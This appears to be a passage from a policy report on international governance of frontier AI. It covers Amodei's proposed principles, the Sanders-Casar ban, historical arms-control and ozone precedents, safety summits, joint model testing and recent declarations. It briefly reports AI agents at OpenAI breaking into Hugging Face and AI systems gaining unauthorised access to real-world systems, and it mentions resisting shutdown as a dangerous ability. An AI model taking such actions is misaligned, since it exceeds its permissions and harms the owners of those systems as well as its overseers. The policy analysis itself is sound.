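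If the wait applies only to a "much" more capable model, a developer might also avoid it by making many small improvements, each below the threshold. To count these gains together, the agency would need to compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company could lengthen it. But the trial will show little about how a company that disliked the rule would behave.

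The fifth principle depends on tests that regulators trust. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Judging models one at a time could then give companies official approval for reckless work. The objection is serious because Anthropic has already found its own biology tests inconclusive. A regulator could put the burden of proof on the developer, who would then have to wait if the results were unclear. Amodei's outline does not specify how much proof a regulator would need.

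It is also unclear whether Anthropic will fight for such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of the essay but says that the only federal bill the company has supported did none of these things. That draft, which the industry wrote in October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. In his essay, Amodei takes the opposite view on state laws. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that Amodei also backs three bills on chip exports, so Bullock seems to be counting only safety legislation. Bullock proposes a fair test, in which someone writes the strong bill that the essay describes and Anthropic then says publicly whether it supports it.

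### The Sanders-Casar ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Work on advanced AI would also pause until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

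The definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Frontier models already match people at many tasks, so a court might find that the ban covered products already on sale. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is closer to the danger the sponsors have in mind, but testing safely for that ability would be very hard.

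According to its summary, the bill would make it American policy to seek agreements that would stop anyone from developing superintelligence. Such agreements matter even more for a ban than for a waiting period, since a domestic ban would leave foreign developers free to continue. Amodei rejects a pause partly for that reason. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that AI too powerful for people to control has to be banned. Sanders compared slowing down to easing off the accelerator on the way to a cliff.

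Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September without releasing the full text, and support for it was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that their leaders have joined calls for legislation. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

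### Whether regulation has to come first

A government that promises to limit the pace of AI development needs some way to make its companies comply. The American government could promise China that no developer would start a certain kind of training run, but China would have good reason to question that promise, because no federal law on frontier AI lets the government inspect such a run or stop it. State laws don't fill this gap. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, and California can't order a pause under SB 53.

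Passing a law would also show good faith, because the country would be restricting its own developers. In a stag hunt, where each side cooperates only if it expects the others to, that would be more convincing than a speech. Officials would also have to work out what to measure and how to inspect a developer, which they would need to know before allowing anyone else to inspect.

A government can lose bargaining power by limiting its own developers before other countries do. If the United States imposes limits unconditionally, China benefits without having to offer anything in return. Congress could avoid this by authorizing an agency to set a strict limit but delaying that limit until other countries adopt an equivalent one. The government could then offer the limit in negotiations and would already have the legal authority to impose it.

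The need for a prior law also varies by country. China has no published rule on the pace of AI development, but its government has many informal ways to direct companies, so it may be able to keep a promise without a new statute. Foreign governments would still struggle to tell whether it had. The European Union has the strongest published rules but few frontier developers, so it can influence sales but has little development of its own to slow.

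Governments can start talking before they regulate at home. The United States agreed to set up an incident channel with China even though it had no federal frontier AI law. In November 2026, governments accepted in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Neither step required anyone to stop a training run. The case for regulating at home first is therefore weak for talks and shared warnings, but strong for a limit on the pace of AI development, because each government needs the power to see and stop what its own developers are doing by the time the limit takes effect.

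## Historical cases: how other dangerous technologies came under international rules

Only one of the best-known government efforts to control a dangerous technology roughly followed the order that Amodei's plan suggests, with company action first, then national law, then a treaty. In most of the others, governments developed the technology themselves, so no company could have gone first.

| Case | Who moved first | What followed | How parties checked compliance |
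|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone layer** | Scientists, then some companies and national governments | Treaty in 1987 | National reports and measurements of the air |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Scientists, in 1974 | National guidelines, but no treaty on the research | Funding bodies and local committees |
| **Biological weapons** | The US government, in 1969 | Treaty in 1972 | No inspections |
| **Baruch Plan** | Scientists and US officials | No agreement | An international authority would have run dangerous plants |
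| **Nuclear non-proliferation** | Governments | Treaty in 1968 | International inspectors |
| **Hotline** | The US and Soviet governments | Agreement in 1963 | Nothing to check |
| **INF missiles** | The US and Soviet governments | Treaty in 1987 | Satellites and each other's inspectors |

### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

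Companies' reactions depended on what they sold. S. C. Johnson, which made household sprays and could use other propellants, said in 1975 that it would give up CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, disputed the theory that they damaged the ozone layer but promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. This promise had the same weakness as many AI safety frameworks, because DuPont decided for itself what evidence was good enough. It went on making CFCs for more than a decade.

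National rules came next. In 1978 American regulators banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The American ban caused fairly little disruption because substitutes were cheap and many customers had already stopped buying the sprays.

CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning were harder to limit than those in spray cans. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits in 1980, producers and users of CFCs formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which argued that the limits would hurt American firms while foreign competitors carried on. The proposal stalled, European governments adopted weaker limits, and world production was rising again by the mid-1980s. America's example on spray cans had not been enough to get other countries to limit the remaining uses.

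The CFC industry changed its position in 1986. British scientists had reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and a lawsuit was forcing the US Environmental Protection Agency to decide whether to regulate further. American producers therefore faced possible new rules at home that wouldn't bind their foreign rivals. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, endorsed an international limit on the growth of production, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

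Historians disagree about how much the science, the threat of regulation and the hope of selling substitutes each influenced the companies. The threat of regulation matters most for AI, because it suggests that a national law may lead to a treaty by giving companies a reason to want their foreign rivals bound too. OpenAI made a similar argument for common standards after its September pause.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989, 15 years after the first warning about CFCs, according to the dates in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it over about a decade. The treaty could take effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so the first to ratify didn't risk acting alone.

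The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members and later to stop exporting to them, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their switch to substitutes. These terms changed the payoffs, as an agreement must do to secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

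The Montreal Protocol has no permanent inspectors. Countries report their own production and trade, and scientists measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists could not detect a secret AI training run in another country this way, because it leaves nothing in the air to measure.

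*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, the availability of alternatives and financial help for poorer countries. But governments signed before the consensus was complete, when scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman still told senators that the evidence didn't call for dramatic cuts, though the company announced within weeks that it would phase out CFCs. Governments can therefore agree on a first limit before the evidence is complete and tighten it later, as they did in 1990 and 1992.

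The lack of a substitute is a bigger problem for AI. DuPont could sell a different refrigerant, but a developer that agreed not to train a more capable model would have nothing equivalent to sell.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them worried about what they might create. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new kinds of resistance to antibiotics. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to consider issuing guidelines for it. The moratorium had no inspectors or penalties, but no scientist is known to have broken it.

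About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that increased with the estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits, and others had to wait until researchers had developed suitably weakened bacteria, so the pace of research depended on progress in containment.

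The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and could withdraw funding from institutions that ignored them. Britain and other countries adopted their own rules. The American guidelines didn't bind private companies. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none, partly because many scientists lobbied against them. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

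Voluntary restraint led to national rules within two years, which supports the first half of the sequence, but no treaty on laboratory research followed. The guidelines spread between countries mainly through scientists and their funders.

The biologists also had advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. A biologist might lose the credit for a discovery because of a seven-month delay, whereas Anthropic had to list a much shorter delay among the risks to its investors.

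The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended, and in those years their government was secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

### Biological weapons

The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme that broke a treaty it had helped to write. President Nixon had ended American work on offensive biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, opened for signature in 1972. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the treaty has no formal inspection process and relies on members to share information voluntarily. The Soviet Union went on to employ tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated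 meat. Defectors eventually exposed the programme.

Nixon's decision is a clear example of a government restraining itself first. It helped make the treaty possible but didn't secure Soviet compliance. The United States also gave up fairly little, since it could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification. They report that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. AI developers would probably raise the same objection.

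### The Baruch Plan

American officials had looked for a way around the limits of inspection as early as 1946. That March, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. No country could have a dangerous plant of its own, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out what a country intended to do with one. The authority would spread its plants among countries so no country would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed.

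Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, changed it. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage. The Soviet Union instead proposed that countries first destroy all atomic bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

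*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that better policymaking would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials were confident that he was years away from one. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed to threaten the Soviet Union's survival, partly because it could reveal targets for an attack. Each proposed sequence of inspection and disarmament also left one side exposed. The same difficulty would arise in an AI agreement that required China to reveal its data centres before the United States gave anything up.

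The case also provides some evidence against putting national law first. Congress was debating how to govern atomic energy at home while diplomats discussed international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think the overlap made international control more partisan and took up the time of scientists who supported it. They suggest the divisions might have been milder if the domestic debate had come afterwards.

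Another lesson is that rival states may see proposed rules as unfair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Chinese officials could make the same complaint about a plan that uses export controls to widen the American lead before negotiations begin.

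### Nuclear safeguards

Governments reached a more modest bargain 22 years later, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. According to Boudreaux, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

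Companies did not initiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some of the national rules came after it. Members without nuclear weapons had to set up national systems to account for nuclear material so that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, could check them.

The agency plans its inspections around two quantities. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material from which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that this is different from a critical mass, the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction. The *detection time* is how long a theft or diversion may go unnoticed. These are the agency's main values:

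| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The detection time should roughly match the time a country would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains the cautious assumption behind this rule, that the country has already built and tested every other part of the bomb. Even so, the goals may be too slow. The IAEA estimates that converting plutonium metal takes only seven to ten days, so an inspector who met the one-month goal could still detect the loss too late.

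Measurement is also difficult. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as accounts.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, but an older version of the IAEA's system repeatedly missed secret sites. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which led governments to give the agency wider powers. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002. The strongest systems' record is encouraging, but it can't include undetected breaches.

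The non-proliferation system also puts few checks on the countries with the most weapons. In the five recognised nuclear powers, the agency monitors only selected facilities under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI agreement would have to restrain the countries leading in AI.

In May 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed to agree at a review conference for the third time in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the failure to a deadlock over Iran. The treaty remains in force, but experts told AFP that its legitimacy had diminished (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).

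### The hotline and missile inspections

Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are closer to what a limit on frontier AI would require, because each superpower had to accept restrictions on itself. They began with a much easier measure, a direct line between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, important messages between the two capitals had taken hours to arrive. The two governments agreed to set up the line in June 1963, at first as a teleprinter link. The line is the obvious precedent for the AI incident channel. Neither side had to inspect the other or change its laws, and both benefited from it even while they kept building weapons.

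The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each side declared its missiles and bases, and inspectors from the other side checked the declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed and made visits at short notice. The Soviet Union had resisted intrusive inspections for decades, but its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted them.

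Inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. The Soviet plant, in Votkinsk, made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that closely resembled part of a banned one. American inspectors used an X-ray scanner to tell the missiles apart, and the two governments restricted what the scanner could examine. AI inspectors would similarly need to tell permitted computing from prohibited computing without seeing a developer's secrets.

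The superpowers accepted inspections of these missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, which mattered more to their security. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. This suggests a sequence in which governments begin with limited checks on each other and extend them as they gain experience, which differs from the sequence in Amodei's plan.

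Research also helped establish these rules. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites. Amodo builds verification equipment for AI, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but governments did need working verification methods before they could rely on them.

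Verification alone can't keep an agreement in force. The United States accused Russia of developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and withdrew in 2019. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, which limited long-range weapons and expired in February 2026.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Inspectors can weigh plutonium and count missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable measurement, because experts can't yet examine the inside of a model and agree on what harm it might do. Unlike someone who steals a bomb, someone who steals a model's weights can also copy them and pass them on without limit.

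The commercial stakes also differ. CFCs made up roughly 2% of DuPont's sales, whereas frontier models are OpenAI's and Anthropic's core product. Customers use the same models for medicine, office work and programming, so a limit on dangerous abilities could also delay useful ones.

AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, so the IAEA can use the same figures for decades. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed compute threshold would allow increasingly dangerous models every year.

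Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can retaliate after any attack. They see no such limit for AI, which would make it harder for either side to feel it had enough. The world had also seen Hiroshima before it discussed the Baruch Plan, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. Other differences could make agreement easier. Today's great powers know more about each other, and Zaidi and Dafoe think their interests are less directly opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union were.

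Baker proposes to address the problem of software by checking the hardware. If dangerous training requires thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can look for chips much as they look for nuclear material. He estimates that the direct costs of inspection would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear safeguards. His optimism depends on researchers developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments building a limited system that they could expand quickly.

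Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because people can draw concepts from it, learn from past mistakes and discuss ambitious ideas more easily. These are fair reasons to study the history, but a government cannot work out from them how likely an AI agreement is to succeed.

### What a few chosen cases can support

Scholars study these cases because they are famous, and they are famous partly because governments tried hard to reach agreement. Dangerous technologies that nobody tried to control are missing from the set, so its share of successes is weak evidence of the chances of bringing AI under international rules. The cases also overlap, since most involve the same two superpowers during the Cold War. A change of Soviet leader helps explain the success of the INF Treaty.

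Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions, not the outcome alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that cites precedents for its articles, similarly cautions that a precedent shows that governments can carry out a measure, not that it will be effective.

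The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not need companies to act first, so company action isn't always necessary for a treaty. Recombinant DNA research had voluntary restraint and then national rules but never got a treaty, so those steps aren't always sufficient. The ozone case suggests that company action followed by national rules can lead to a treaty, but it also had substitutes for the harmful chemicals, visible damage and trade penalties, and it is impossible to tell from one case which of these were necessary.

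History offers few examples of dangerous technologies coming under international rules quickly. Governments signed a treaty on CFCs 13 years after the first warning about them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis, but that agreement did not limit any weapons.

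## Shared science, joint testing and common standards among many countries

Most of what large groups of countries have agreed about frontier AI since 2023, like the hotline, places no limit on development. Instead, governments pool evidence, test models together and work on common standards. This cooperation needs no prior law and little trust, so it can start early. It could also produce some of what a limit on the pace of development would need, such as measurements that rival governments accept.

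### The summits from Bletchley to Geneva

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All 28 governments there and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*. They agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop national policies, including safety tests, though each could still regulate in its own way.

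| Summit | What governments agreed to do | Position of the main AI powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, November 2023** | Study the risks of frontier AI together | The United States and China both signed |
| **Seoul, May 2024** | Link their AI safety institutes and work out thresholds for severe risk | China did not sign |
| **Paris, February 2025** | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | The United States and Britain refused to sign |
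| **New Delhi, February 2026** | Spread the benefits of AI, mostly through voluntary schemes | The United States and China both signed |

Governments came closest to discussing a limit in Seoul, where the companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. Ministers agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and they wanted proposals ready for the next summit. China took part in the meeting but did not join the ministers' statement.

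The Paris summit produced no thresholds. Its statement, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), is largely about serving the public interest and bridging digital divides. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned against "excessive regulation" and that Britain cited its national interest. Britain also complained that the text had too little on national security. No single change to the wording would have satisfied both governments. Safety work continued in a side track, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes as an effort to improve what earlier summits had set up.

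The United States and China both signed again in New Delhi, but the declaration did not require either country to change how its companies build models. Four summits are too few to prove a rule, but the only texts both countries have signed are the broadest ones, and China did not join the one statement on thresholds for severe risk.

The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027. Japan wants to host a later one, and President Emmanuel Macron of France supports the idea, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

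### Shared evidence

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel, but independent scientists led by Yoshua Bengio write the report and decide its contents. The report assesses the evidence without recommending policies. On climate change, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each major scientific review line by line, which is slow but makes the findings harder for them to dispute later. The AI scientists can publish faster without this approval, but governments can more easily ignore their findings. The United States backed the first full edition in January 2025 but not the second, a year later.

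The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly voted to appoint the panel's 40 members in February 2026, and the United States was one of two countries that voted against.

The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He had to ask because the panel cannot require companies to share data. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained the next day that technology companies were bypassing the panel and the UN.

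Shared evidence matters most if the United States and China are in a stag hunt, because leaders who come to believe that a race is dangerous for everyone have more reason to hold back. But neither government can learn from a scientific review whether the other is holding back. Such reviews also rely mainly on published research, while a few companies hold the most relevant facts about automated AI research.

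### Joint tests

AI safety institutes can produce new evidence by testing models themselves. In November 2024, institutes and officials from nine countries and the European Union formed an international network in San Francisco. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) lists the countries as the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. China wasn't among them. The members promised to work together on research, share methods for testing models and interpreting the results, and help other countries take part.

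They had already tried one joint test, on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B. Jackson reports that the testers examined its general knowledge, its ability in several languages, and "closed-domain hallucinations", which are answers that go beyond the material the model was told to use. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently. This would be a serious problem for an international limit, because two governments could test the same model honestly and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

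Singapore led a second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered five areas: privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. People and a language model both graded the answers.

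The safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some types of harm, than in others. The automated grader's reliability also varied, so a country that relied on it alone could get a misleading result. The testers concluded that they needed translations suited to local culture and clearer instructions for the human graders. The result of a test that seems objective in English can therefore depend on many small decisions when another country repeats it.

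In 2025, the institutes ran a third exercise, which tested agents on leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, and did not set out to rate the models.

These exercises are useful groundwork because they reveal sources of disagreement before anything important depends on the results. But the network would not penalize a developer that did badly in one. All three also began before the agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, and none shows that the institutes could test a company's newest internal model together. A government might hesitate to share such a model's dangerous abilities even with an ally.

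Coordination may be easier between two close allies than among many countries. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to develop compatible security standards, exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and consider coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026).

### Certifying countries

Common standards have more effect if breaking them has a cost. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than individual companies. It would work in three steps:

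1. Member governments agree on minimum standards for how a country oversees its AI developers.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws and regulators meet those standards.
3. Members refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries the chips that AI needs.

Each government would still write its own laws and license its own companies. International inspectors would mostly examine regulators rather than AI developers, so they would see fewer trade secrets.

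Civil aviation already works roughly this way. A United Nations agency sets safety standards and audits national aviation authorities. American officials also check foreign authorities against those standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add flights to the United States. Mexican airlines faced this restriction from 2021 to 2023. The Financial Action Task Force takes a similar approach to money laundering. It lists countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them.

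Both systems depend heavily on the pressure created by the size of the American market and the importance of the dollar. An AI scheme that left out the United States would lack that pressure. The organisation running the scheme would also have to decide first whether to certify the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers but has no federal law on frontier AI. If it applied its standards strictly, it would have to refuse, but relaxing them to certify the country would make the certificate nearly worthless.

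AI is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a car with help from an uncertified model. Import rules, like other conditions on market access, also wouldn't cover any model that a developer keeps for its own research.

Nobody has built such a scheme for frontier AI, though some governments are trying certification on a small scale. Macron said in November 2026 that companies would accept, in principle, audits and certification before models reach children, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He wants Europe to regulate on this basis and then push the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same.

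### The call for an international agency

On 21 September 2026, a group of political leaders asked for a more ambitious institution in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The call asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

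The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. The leaders did not create an agency, say what the thresholds should be or set up a testing system.

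They also chose not to ask for a slowdown. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, who organised the appeal with Norway's prime minister, would personally like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that he left the design open so that governments suspicious of the UN could still join, and that he hopes both the United States and China eventually will.

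President Trump responded the next day by telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. American companies had been more receptive, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported on their support for an international body in the summer. The companies' actions had not persuaded their own government, although they may have helped to persuade others. The leaders cited recent cases of AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems, which the public knows about partly because companies disclosed them.

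Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, thinks the leaders are wrong to focus on a worldwide agreement, which would take years to negotiate. He says the European Union and the United States could already act against developers under existing European rules and laws on hacking. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants executives to face prison and companies to face fines in the billions. An international agency could add oversight of training and internal research, which the European Union's powers mostly don't cover, but only in countries that agreed to admit it.

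### The Paris call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Macron brought governments and companies together around the Paris call for AI safety and security, a text they could sign at once. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) takes these names from a statement by the Canadian prime minister's office and also lists four civil society organisations.

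ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out what each group promised:

- Developers will publish the abilities, limits and known risks of their advanced models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and have a way to shut them down.
- Governments will clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. They also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.
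- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating risk, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It will draw on the work of the institutes' network, which now has a new name.
- Signatories will put test results that aren't sensitive into a public repository, using a standard format. They will improve early warnings about serious incidents and study whether they need a dedicated international mechanism.

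The repository may be the most valuable of these. Developers currently describe their models' risks in their own formats, which makes the risks hard to compare. If the same test produced very different results for two companies, governments would at least know what to investigate.

BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration. Of the six developers that Stanford HAI placed in the top tier in March 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, attended the meeting but did not sign for the United States. The leaders of Britain and Japan also took part. Neither country was on the Canadian list, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counted Japan among the first supporters. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, stressed afterwards that countries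 could take different approaches to supervising models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Libnanews also reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. The Paris call is weaker in that respect than the Seoul commitments, which set a deadline. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. His criticism seems right for duties that are burdensome to companies. Easier ones, such as using a common format for test results, could succeed without penalties if customers or investors came to expect them.

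### The San Francisco Declaration

Six days after the Paris call, the United States signed an AI declaration of its own with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They belong to Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains that the United States began in December 2025.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories agree to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, power systems and communications networks, and sensitive technology that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. They also want to depend less on risky suppliers and help enforce each other's protective rules. They refer to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, although a footnote allows for the ordinary name.

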